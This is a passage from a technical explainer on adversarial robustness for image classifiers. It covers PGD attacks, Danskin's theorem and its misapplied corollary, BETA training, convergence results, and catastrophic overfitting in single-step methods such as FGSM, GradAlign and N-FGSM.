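The attack also needs a loss to maximize. It can't use the number of errors, which is flat almost everywhere and so has no useful gradient. It instead uses a surrogate loss, a smooth function that tends to rise as an error gets closer. Cross-entropy is the natural choice in training, because the weights are trained to minimize the same loss. A common alternative is the margin loss, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. Gowal and colleagues found the two about equally good on most models. Using both may strengthen the attack. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), switching from cross-entropy to a margin-type loss within one run lowered measured robust accuracy by 1.05 or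 1.39 percentage points on average, depending on the margin loss.

Restarts deal with a different problem, which no step size can fix. Gowal and colleagues illustrate it with a single pixel and three classes. Increasing the pixel value brings one wrong class closer to the correct one, but never past it inside the ball, while decreasing the value lets the other wrong class overtake. The margin loss is V-shaped, and PGD climbs whichever side it starts on, so one random start succeeds half the time and two succeed 75% of the time. In a million random linear classifiers of this kind, PGD with two starts found an error in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. When the classifier is linear, attacking each wrong class separately always finds an error if there is one.

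Each restart takes as much computation as the first run. For testing, Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning the other settings with a single start and then using any remaining computation for restarts. In training, Mądry and colleagues used one start per image, since each image comes up many times and the attack draws a new starting point each time.

### What the loss surface looks like

A deep network's loss can have many local maxima within the ball, and PGD stops at whichever one it climbs. Earlier researchers had expected finding the true maximum to be infeasible, so they used a linear approximation instead. To examine the loss surface directly, Mądry and colleagues took several test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the L∞ ball, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. They tested both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

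The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. They were much lower for the adversarially trained networks. In a smaller set of 20 runs per image, the loss rose similarly from every starting point and levelled off quickly.

The maxima were about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be, which on MNIST with ε = 0.3 is an L2 distance of about 6.9. The angles between them were close to 90 degrees, as is usual for random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Along a straight line from one maximum to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Harmful changes thus seem to be spread through the ball, and many different searches reach about the same loss.

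Some of the changes that PGD found pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so an attack that uses only that gradient, such as FGSM, cannot find them.

### The first-order conjecture

A first-order attack uses only the loss and its gradient with respect to the input. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no such attack will find much higher loss than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack. They compared limiting the attacker in this way to cryptography, where a system only has to be safe from attackers with a realistic amount of computing time. They considered the class broad enough to be useful because nearly all large optimisation problems in machine learning are solved with first-order methods.

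This is a weaker guarantee than a low robust loss gives, because it only covers changes that gradient methods can find. In *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, a talk on the same work, Mądry called this the key caveat and noted that much higher maxima could exist that first-order methods cannot easily reach.

The restarts limit how common such maxima could be, but not how high. If a better maximum attracted 3 of every 100,000 starting points, the experiment would have had a 95% chance of finding it for that image. The experiment could easily miss rarer ones, even if they attracted points from a wide region, because a wide region can fill very little of a high-dimensional ball. A region that spans 98% of the ball's width along each of MNIST's 784 axes fills only about one ten-millionth of the ball's volume. All the runs also used the same method, so they could all miss the same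 maxima.

Better evidence comes from people who tried to beat PGD. The *MNIST challenge* (2017) invited researchers to attack a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained, and published its weights in October 2017. The organisers accepted submissions until May 2022. These are some of the white-box results with ε = 0.3:

| Attack | Year | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 2017 | 92.52% |
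| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 2017 | 89.62% |
| MultiTargeted, PGD aimed at each wrong class in turn | 2019 | 88.36% |
| Square Attack, a random search without gradients | 2020 | 88.25% |
| Guided Local Attack | 2021 | 88.00% |

The conjecture held up well for this network. Nearly four years of work lowered the accuracy only 1.62 percentage points below the PGD-with-restarts result, a difference of 162 of the 10,000 test images. Gowal and colleagues achieved most of that reduction by tuning ordinary PGD, which brought the accuracy to 88.21%. The Square Attack result is especially useful because that attack does not use gradients, and it did not find many errors that PGD had missed.

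But it held up only when PGD was run carefully. A single 100-step run missed at least 452 images that the best attack could break, and the attack used in training is even shorter. Restarts that reach similar losses can still end in different labels, because a small difference in loss can decide whether the network makes an error. The challenge also covered only one network, which was trained on PGD examples. PGD can miss far more when a defence masks its gradients, so testers now add other attacks.

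### The 2017 training runs

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional layers, of 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. For CIFAR-10, they used a much larger residual network, in which shortcuts carry signals past some layers. Under the strongest white-box attacks, accuracy was 89.3% for the MNIST network and 45.8% for the CIFAR-10 network.

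The networks were more accurate against attackers who could not see their weights. When the attacker built PGD examples on an independently trained copy, accuracy was 95.7% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10. The networks were also tested against white-box PGD using the margin-type loss of Carlini and Wagner, whose attacks had broken defensive distillation. Accuracy was then 94.0% on MNIST and 46.8% on CIFAR-10, slightly higher than against PGD with cross-entropy.

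The MNIST result depended partly on thresholding, which suits black-and-white digits. Mądry and colleagues found that the trained network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter returns zero for any pixel below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, raising a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 doesn't change the filter's output. The network learned this from the attacked examples alone. When the researchers built the same features into a network by hand but left out adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

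Photographs have few pure blacks and whites, so thresholds offer much less protection there. Mădry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". Later attacks lowered the network's accuracy only slightly, to 44.03% with Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack. The RobustBench leaderboard lists the network at 44.04%, 79th of 99 entries. The leading model, trained with 300 million synthetic images, scores 73.71%.

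## Updating the weights at the attacked inputs

Once PGD has found a perturbation for every image in a batch, the training program changes the weights to lower the loss at the attacked images. In practice this is ordinary training on altered inputs. But PGD chose each perturbation for the old weights, and a different one may produce a higher loss with the new weights, so it is not obvious that the step lowers the robust loss.

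### The training loop

The whole method fits in a few lines. The attack's symbols mean the same as before, and η is the learning rate, which scales each weight update.

```
start with random weights θ
repeat until training ends:
    draw a batch of labelled images (x, y)
    for each (x, y) in the batch:
        δ ← random point in the perturbation set S
        repeat k times:
            g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input
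            δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(g) )
    hold every δ fixed
    G ← batch average of the gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y)
        with respect to θ
    θ ← θ − η · G
```

The weights stay fixed during the attack, and the perturbations stay fixed during the weight update. The program then discards the perturbations and attacks each image again the next time it comes up, because the network has changed by then. In this version the attacked images replace the originals, so the network trains on an unaltered image only if PGD happens to leave it unchanged.

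In smooth cases, the slope of the robust loss can be computed with δ held fixed, even though the worst δ depends on θ. The chain rule adds a term for how δ moves when the weights change, but in these cases that term is zero. If the worst δ lies inside the ball, the loss is flat there, so a tiny shift in δ doesn't change the loss. If the worst δ sits at a corner of an L∞ ball, it usually stays there when the weights change slightly.

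For example, suppose a network has one weight, θ, and its loss is θδ − δ², where the perturbation δ may lie between −1 and 1. For θ near 1, the worst δ is θ/2, so the robust loss is θ²/4, and its slope at θ = 1 is 0.5. Differentiating θδ − δ² with respect to θ gives the same slope when δ is held at 0.5, its worst value at θ = 1.

### Danskin's theorem

The general form of this argument is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. For a single image, write g(θ, δ) for the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) and φ(θ) for its maximum over S. The theorem assumes that S is closed and bounded, as an Lp ball is, and that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and varies continuously. It concerns the directional derivative φ′(θ; h), the rate at which φ begins to change when the weights set off from θ in the direction h. Danskin proved that

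φ′(θ; h) = max over δ* of h · ∇g(θ, δ*),

where ∇g is the gradient with respect to θ and δ* ranges over all the maximisers, the changes in S that reach the highest loss. If there is only one maximiser, φ has an ordinary gradient at θ, and it equals ∇g(θ, δ*). The program can then find the worst change, treat it as a constant and backpropagate as usual.

Mądry and colleagues used the theorem to justify their weight update, but acknowledged that two of its conditions fail for their networks. First, the networks contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so the gradient jumps where a unit's input is zero. They argued that training will practically never land exactly on such a point. Second, PGD finds local maxima of the loss, which may not be the highest in the ball. They proposed applying the theorem to a smaller set around the local maximum,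 within which it is the highest point. The update then lowers the loss for an attacker confined to that smaller set, but may not lower it for a worse change elsewhere in the ball.

Other researchers accept the inexact version because it works in practice. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply when the inner problem is solved only approximately, but notes that the trained networks do well in tests against the kind of perturbation used in training. Liang and colleagues warn that the weight gradient can be misleading if the attack stops far below the maximum, and add that people usually stop the attack early in practice.

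Mądry and colleagues' main evidence was experimental. The loss on attacked training images fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with sharp drops on CIFAR-10 whenever they reduced the learning rate. This shows that the updates work against the changes PGD finds, but not that the true robust loss also fell, because they measured the loss using the same attack they trained against.

### The false corollary

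Mądry and colleagues also stated a corollary for cases with several maximisers. They wrote that computing the weight gradient at any one of them and moving the weights against it lowers the robust loss, as long as that gradient is not zero.

Their proof sets h equal to this gradient. One of the terms in Danskin's maximum is then h · h, the squared length of h, so φ′(θ; h) is at least that large and therefore positive. This proves that moving along the gradient raises the robust loss. They concluded that moving against it must lower the loss, which would follow if φ had an ordinary gradient, because reversing the direction would then reverse the sign of the slope. Where several maximisers tie, φ can have a kink, and it may rise in both directions. The slope in the direction −h is

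φ′(θ; −h) = −(min over δ* of h · ∇g(θ, δ*)).

This is negative only if h · ∇g is positive at every maximiser. If h · ∇g is negative at even one maximiser, the robust loss rises.

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, pointed out the error and gave a counterexample. A lecture by one of them, Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, contains a very short one:

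f(x) = max over δ in [−1, 1] of xδ = |x|.

Here x represents the weights. At x = 0 the product xδ is zero for every δ, so every δ is a maximiser. Suppose the attack returns δ = 1. The gradient of xδ with respect to x is then 1, so following the corollary means decreasing x. A step of 0.1 takes x to −0.1 and raises f from 0 to 0.1. A step of 0.001 still raises f, to 0.001, so a smaller learning rate does not prevent the increase.

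Every step from x = 0 has to go up because x = 0 is already the minimum of |x|, but the same failure can occur where the loss could still fall. In a made-up example, a network has two weights, both at zero, and is trained on one image with two equally harmful changes, A and B. The loss is 1 + 2θ₁ + θ₂ at A and 1 − θ₁ + θ₂ at B, so the weight gradients are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). The table shows the results with a learning rate of 0.1.

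| Update | New weights | Loss at A | Loss at B | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Against A's gradient | (−0.2, −0.1) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Against A's gradient, then B's | (−0.1, −0.2) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Against (0, 1) | (0, −0.1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Training on A halves the loss at A but raises the loss at B, so the robust loss is then the loss at B. Training on B first would also raise the robust loss to 1.1. But a step in the direction (0, −1) lowers both losses.

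Exact ties are probably rare in a real network, but near ties cause the same trouble at ordinary learning rates. If the loss at B starts at 0.95 instead of 1, A is the only maximiser, and Danskin's theorem guarantees that a small enough step against the gradient at A lowers the robust loss. But a step of 0.1 still raises it to 1.05, and only steps below 0.05 lower it. Near ties also seem to be common. Cevher's talk slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, show Mądry and colleagues' finding that attacks from different starting points end at separate perturbations with similar losses.

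### Combining several maximisers

Danskin's formula also suggests a fix, which is to move in the direction that makes the largest slope as negative as possible. This direction is opposite to the shortest weighted average of the maximisers' gradients. In the example, that average is one third of A's gradient plus two thirds of B's, which gives (0, 1), the direction in the last row of the table.

Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), a method from Latorre and colleagues, computes several approximate maximisers for each update and uses them to find a direction that lowers the robust loss. Each extra maximiser requires another attack, so an update takes more computation than one with a single PGD run.

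Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with PGD training on CIFAR-10. To match the theory, they used networks with smooth activations instead of ReLU and without batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network using averages over the batch. On these networks, they found that robustness rose faster early in training with DDi and that training was more stable. But PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, and they wrote that current theory could not explain why.

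The made-up example suggests why a bad update may do little harm. After the step against A's gradient, B becomes the worst change, so the next attack finds B and the next step corrects the weights. Together, the two steps reduce the loss to 0.9. For a linear classifier with a convex loss, the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient, a generalised slope that exists even at a kink. A theorem shows that following subgradients with suitably shrinking steps leads to the minimum value, even though individual steps may increase the loss. No comparable theorem covers deep networks in general, but Cevher remarks in a lecture that the lack of guaranteed descent does not seem to matter in practice.

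*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) casts doubt on some of DDi's apparent gains in text classification. The paper applied DDi to classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. Under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, the DDi-trained classifier still labelled 56.5% of reviews correctly. The researchers then divided its logits by a constant, chosen to match its confidence more closely to its accuracy, and attacked this modified copy. The resulting examples cut the original classifier's accuracy to 18.4%, about the same as the 18.8% for a classifier without adversarial training. Extreme confidence had disrupted the attack's search, much as it had with defensive distillation. A PGD-trained classifier had the same problem, with its accuracy falling from 58.0% to 17.7%.

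### What a cross-entropy attacker can miss

An attack that always found the highest loss could still miss an adversarial example. The attacker wants a wrong label, but PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the correct label. That probability can be very low while the correct label is still the most likely one.

Suppose an attacker can make either of two changes to an image given to a ten-class classifier. With the first change, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and each of the other nine about 0.099. The prediction is still right, but the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.11, or 2.21. With the second, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, so the prediction is wrong but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises this loss picks the first change, so the attack fails even though the second change would have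 succeeded.

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, based their criticism of standard adversarial training on examples of this kind. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Minimising this bound makes sense for the defender because the error cannot exceed it, but maximising it is less useful to the attacker because the bound can rise while the error stays at zero.

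The range of losses where this mistake is possible grows with the number of classes. A wrong prediction has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, while a correct prediction among K classes can have a loss of almost ln K. That upper limit is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for ImageNet's 1,000. Any loss between the two limits can come from either a correct or a wrong prediction. With two classes, both limits are ln 2, so there is no overlap.

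Robey and colleagues also gave an example where the perturbation that exactly maximises cross-entropy fails to cause a misclassification. A linear classifier takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and gives three classes the logits −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), the correct class is the first, and the attacker has an L2 budget of 0.8.

| Attack | Change | Logits after the change | Cross-entropy | Result |
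|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | Correct |
| Highest cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Correct |
| Highest margin for class 3 | (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Wrong |

Maximizing cross-entropy favors lowering the first logit, which makes both wrong classes more likely. The successful attack lowers it less and uses the rest of the budget to raise the logit of one wrong class. More steps or restarts would not help the cross-entropy attack, because it has already reached the maximum loss.

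### Separate objectives for attacker and defender

Their remedy gives each player a different objective. For every wrong class j, the attacker computes the negative margin, the logit of class j minus the logit of the correct class. It is positive exactly when the network prefers class j to the correct one. The full problem is

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x + δ*, y) ],

where δ* is the change in S that gives the largest negative margin for any wrong class.

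This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem contains the solution of another. The usual min-max objective is a zero-sum game because the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. Here the attacker maximises a margin while the defender minimises cross-entropy, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Robey and colleagues proved that if the largest negative margin over S is positive, δ* produces an adversarial example, and if that maximum is negative, no adversarial example exists in S. The proof works for any classifier but requires the true maximum, so a gradient search that finds no positive margin does not prove that none exists.

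A low enough robust loss still limits how often any attacker can succeed, as it does in the original min-max argument, so their further claim that using cross-entropy for both players voids all guarantees of robustness goes too far. The bilevel objective gives a tighter bound, because the loss at δ* cannot exceed the highest loss in S. If the two changes in the ten-class example were the only ones allowed, the loss for that image would be 2.21 under the min-max objective and 0.71 under the bilevel objective.

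It is less clear whether cross-entropy is the right loss for the defender. Robey and colleagues cite two papers which claim that, for linear models, minimising a convex loss is never guaranteed to minimise the worst-case error, and a third that disputes this.

Robey and colleagues call their attack BETA, for Best Targeted Attack. It runs a PGD-style search on the margin of each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. This is close to Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack, but Robey and colleagues extended the theory beyond linear classifiers and used the attack in training. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes per image, so ten steps of BETA need 90 input gradients, compared with ten for PGD. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they would need 9,990.

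As a test of trained models, BETA nearly matched AutoAttack in about a fifth of the time on average. With 30 steps, the robust accuracies it gave for nine leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench differed from AutoAttack's by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points. But a targeted version of PGD already in AutoAttack matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine when it also ran for 30 steps. The gain seems to come mostly from targeting particular wrong classes, which other attacks do too.

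Robey and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. They tested the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images, and the last one. Each robust accuracy below is the lowest that any of their five test attacks produced.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
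| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.0% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

At the best checkpoint, 10-step BETA training improved robust accuracy by only 0.7 points over PGD, though clean accuracy rose too. The difference grew to 4.7 points at the last checkpoint because BETA training avoided robust overfitting, the late fall in robust test accuracy. BETA used nine times as many attack gradients for the same number of steps, so some of its advantage may come from the extra search rather than the new objective. A defender who saves the best checkpoint can get most of the benefit by using PGD, with much less computation.

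### When training converges

Even with a perfect attack and a valid descent direction, the weights might never converge to a good solution, because the robust loss of a deep network is non-convex in the weights. The attacker's problem is also non-concave in the input. Most convergence proofs therefore simplify one or both problems.

Results for linear classifiers suggest that the size of the weight update matters. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved that training by alternating best responses, in which the attacker and then the defender fully optimise against the other's last move, may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a simple statistical model. The game nevertheless has a unique pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone, and the classifier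 at that equilibrium is robust.

The counterexample from earlier shows how this can happen. Let the defender choose x and the attacker δ, both between −1 and 1, with loss xδ. If the attacker plays δ = 1, the defender's best response is x = −1. The attacker then switches to δ = −1, the defender switches to x = 1, and this repeats forever, while the robust loss |x| stays at its highest possible value. If the defender instead moves x by 0.1 each time, x moves from 1 towards zero and then stays within 0.1 of it. The training loop resembles the second procedure because it makes one small weight update per attack.

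*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training* (2019) proved a related result for linearly separable data. If the defender retrains from scratch after each attack and may end up with any classifier that fits the examples, reaching a large margin can take exponentially many rounds. Gradient updates on adversarial examples take only polynomially many rounds, while gradient training without adversarial examples can take exponentially many steps.

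In ordinary, non-adversarial training, the gap between a linear model's margin and its limit shrinks at a rate of about 1/ln t after t steps, so halving the gap means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) proved that the robustness margin of a small non-linear network also converges slowly when the network is trained this way on just two points, −1 and 1.

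Some proofs cover adversarial training of non-linear networks, under strong assumptions. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) considers inputs made of patches that carry either a class signal or noise. After an initial phase, the adversarial training loss falls towards zero at least as fast as about 1/t, with high probability. This result covers only the training examples, and a network can fit those without being robust on new ones. According to Robey and colleagues, Mianjy and Arora obtained convergence guarantees for two-class problems by having the attacker maximise a "reflected" form of cross-entropy, so the two players again have different objectives.

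More recent work treats parts of the problem separately. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) gives conditions for convergence in games where neural networks produce the players' moves. These conditions apply when the underlying game is convex for one player and concave for the other, even though the networks make the problem non-convex in their weights. The paper also proves convergence for certain attacks that optimise the input of a very wide network with fixed random weights, but this result does not cover the trained networks that adversarial training has to attack. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) derives the exact course of the weight updates made by stochastic gradient descent under L2 attacks in high dimensions.

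Another line of theory keeps the defender's problem non-convex but makes the attacker's easier by assuming the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition. For an unconstrained maximisation, this condition requires the gradient to be large wherever the value is far below its maximum, so a search can't get stuck at a poor local maximum. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026) shows that even under this condition, the standard method of alternating or simultaneous gradient steps is not the best possible. The attacker's problem in PGD training is harder because the loss within a ball can have many separate local maxima.

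A network that converges is still not robust if the lowest robust loss it can reach is high. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by starting with a network that had convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and repeatedly doubling its size. When trained against PGD, networks that were too small learned to give every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate. The loss on PGD examples fell as the networks grew.

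## Single-step training and why it can fail suddenly

Larger networks resist PGD better, but each pass through them takes longer, and PGD training needs many passes. Each attack step adds a forward and a backward pass to those of the weight update, so training with k steps takes about k + 1 times the computation of ordinary training, or about eight times for 7-step PGD and twice for a single-step attack.

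*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a wide residual network took 780 minutes to train normally on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes, nearly four days, with 7-step PGD training. On ImageNet, one earlier group had used 53 graphics processors for adversarial training and another had used 128. Researchers keep trying to make do with one step because multi-step training takes so much computation.

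### How a network defeats a weak attacker

Mądry and colleagues also trained their wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, with a budget of 8/255. It then classified 95.1% of test images correctly under FGSM and 0.0% under 7-step PGD. Its accuracy on unaltered images was only 90.3%, so the FGSM perturbations must have been helping it classify the images.

FGSM perturbations can help the network classify an image because FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label. In what researchers call label leaking, the network can learn weights for which the signs of that gradient form a class-specific pattern, which it then recognises. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the network overfitting the very restricted set of examples that FGSM produces. Their transfer tests fit this explanation: an FGSM-trained network scored 92.2% on FGSM examples built from another FGSM-trained copy, but 53.7%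 on those built from an ordinarily trained one.

The loss surface can also become curved inside the ball. In a made-up example, let t be the fraction of the budget used in FGSM's direction, and let the loss be 0.1 + 8t(1 − t). The slope at t = 0 is 8, so FGSM takes the full step to t = 1, where the loss is back at 0.1. Halfway along, the loss is 2.1, so the correct label has a probability of 0.12. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget reaches this point in two steps. Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss at the end of the step but may leave the peak halfway along.

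*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports signs of such humps in the loss. PGD tended to change pixels by amounts between zero and ε when attacking a network that had failed in this way, whereas most of its changes against a robust network were close to the full ε. With small budgets, the loss is often nearly linear across the ball, so FGSM finds much the same changes as PGD.

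### "Free" training

Shafahi and colleagues' method uses one backward pass to compute the gradients with respect to both the weights and the input. It trains on each batch m times in a row. Each time, it updates the weights using the current attacked images, then moves the perturbation by ε in the direction of the sign of the input gradient from the same pass and clips the result to the ball. Dividing the number of epochs (passes through the training data) by m keeps the total computation about the same as in ordinary training.

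The savings come with two compromises. Each perturbation step uses a gradient computed before the latest weight update, and each new batch starts with the perturbation left over from the previous batch, which was computed for different images.

With m = 8, free training took 785 minutes on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with ten restarts was 46.3%, compared with 45.5% for the 7-step PGD-trained network. Its clean accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 87.3%. Fewer repeats made the network much less robust, with 33.4% robust accuracy at m = 2.

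### FGSM with a random start

Wong and colleagues suspected that free training worked mainly because its perturbations did not start at zero. They therefore went back to FGSM, but started it at a random point in the ball, took one step of size α and clipped the result. They tested the trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 50-step PGD and ten restarts, at a budget of 8/255:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
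|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

"Fast Is Better Than Free" concludes that single-step training with a random start is as effective as PGD training, but its CIFAR-10 results show a gap of 4.6 points. The gap was much smaller on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, where the single-step method reached 88.8% and PGD 89.9%. Mixed-integer programming on these small MNIST networks gave exact robust accuracies of 96.8% and 96.7%, respectively, at a budget of 0.1. Single-step training can therefore produce real robustness, at least in that setting.

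Most of the speed-up came from changes other than the single step. Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 6 minutes, while Mądry and colleagues' original code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. But a different network, a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run, and lower-precision arithmetic together cut 7-step PGD training to 17 minutes. Using one step instead of seven then made training just under three times faster. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, their method reached 43.4% robust accuracy in 12 hours, and free training reached 43.3% in 52 hours.

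### The collapse in a training curve

Wong and colleagues coined the term catastrophic overfitting for the failure that produces the zeros in their table. A network trained with a single-step attack becomes moderately robust, then suddenly loses nearly all its resistance to multi-step attacks, whereas the decline in robust overfitting is gradual.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, plotted a typical case on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For more than 20 epochs, the loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%. Accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so someone who monitored only that attack would have seen an improvement.

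Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 25 batches and found that the drop in robust accuracy took only 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. The FGSM and PGD directions gradually diverged over the preceding 200 to 300 batches, which gave a brief warning. A weak test can miss the collapse. Robust accuracy measured with three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the model.

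Wong and colleagues' simplest remedy is to run 5-step PGD on one training batch after each epoch and stop training when accuracy drops. With this check, FGSM without a random start reached 38.9% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training had ended early.

A random start mostly postpones the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but that robust accuracy at 10/255 was zero.

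### Why a random start helps

Plain FGSM changes almost every pixel by exactly ε, so Wong and colleagues suggested that the network never learns to handle smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with 10-step PGD but moving each final perturbation to a corner of the ball, where every pixel changes by the full ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so training on smaller changes does not seem to be necessary.

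They argued that the random start works by making perturbations shorter, because clipping cuts off part of the step. For d pixel values, and ignoring the limits on brightness, the average squared L2 length is

d(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

With α = 1.25ε, a perturbation from the random-start method has a typical length of 0.89ε√d, compared with ε√d for plain FGSM. At a budget of 8/255, that is about the length of a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Plain FGSM with a 7/255 step scored 45.4%, close to the 45.6% with a random start, while plain FGSM with a full step scored 36.4%. All three runs used early stopping. A shorter perturbation stays closer to the original image, where the linear approximation is more accurate.

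*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, that a random start lets the network recover after a collapse. In its main experiment, FGSM training without a random start switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network recovered several times and stayed robust. This shows that recovery is possible, but the PGD examples may have caused it, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what a random start does.

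### Keeping the gradients aligned

FGSM requires the input gradient to stay roughly constant across the ball. To measure this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. During the collapse at epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

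The same thing happened in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise. Setting it to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the researchers could not trace the collapse to particular filters, so they added a general penalty to the training loss:

λ(1 − cos(∇L(θ, x, y), ∇L(θ, x + η, y))),

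where η is a random point in the ball, the gradients are with respect to the input and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They called the method GradAlign. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without early stopping, with the same budget in training and testing.

| Training attack | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| Free, m = 8 | 45.9% | 0.0% |
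| PGD, 2 steps | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.0% | 33.2% |

GradAlign prevented collapse even at 32/255, the largest budget tested. It trailed 10-step PGD by 2.5 points at 8/255 and 4.4 at 16/255. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it trailed by 10 points at 8/255 and 14 at 12/255, so avoiding collapse does not make a single step as good as ten. GradAlign also takes about three times as long as FGSM training, because lowering the penalty requires differentiating through the gradients.

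### Larger noise, no clipping

In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) proposed N-FGSM, a remedy that takes less compute. It adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to each pixel, takes a full FGSM step of size ε from there, and does not clip the result back to the ball. A pixel can therefore change by up to 3ε in training, although the attacker at test time may change it by only ε.

N-FGSM avoids collapse where methods with shorter perturbations fail, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that perturbation length alone causes collapse. Its typical perturbation is about 1.5ε√d long, if the noise and the gradient signs are unrelated. The amount of noise matters. With noise of only ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, but a step of 1.5ε led to collapse. De Jorge and colleagues found that networks trained with N-FGSM had smooth loss surfaces similar to those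 from GradAlign, which suggests that the noise indirectly penalizes curvature.

N-FGSM avoided sudden failure at perturbation budgets (ε) up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN. It needed noise of 3ε for SVHN at 12/255 and 4ε for a wider CIFAR-10 network at 16/255. It matched or beat GradAlign in a third of the time, but fell further behind 10-step PGD as the budget grew.

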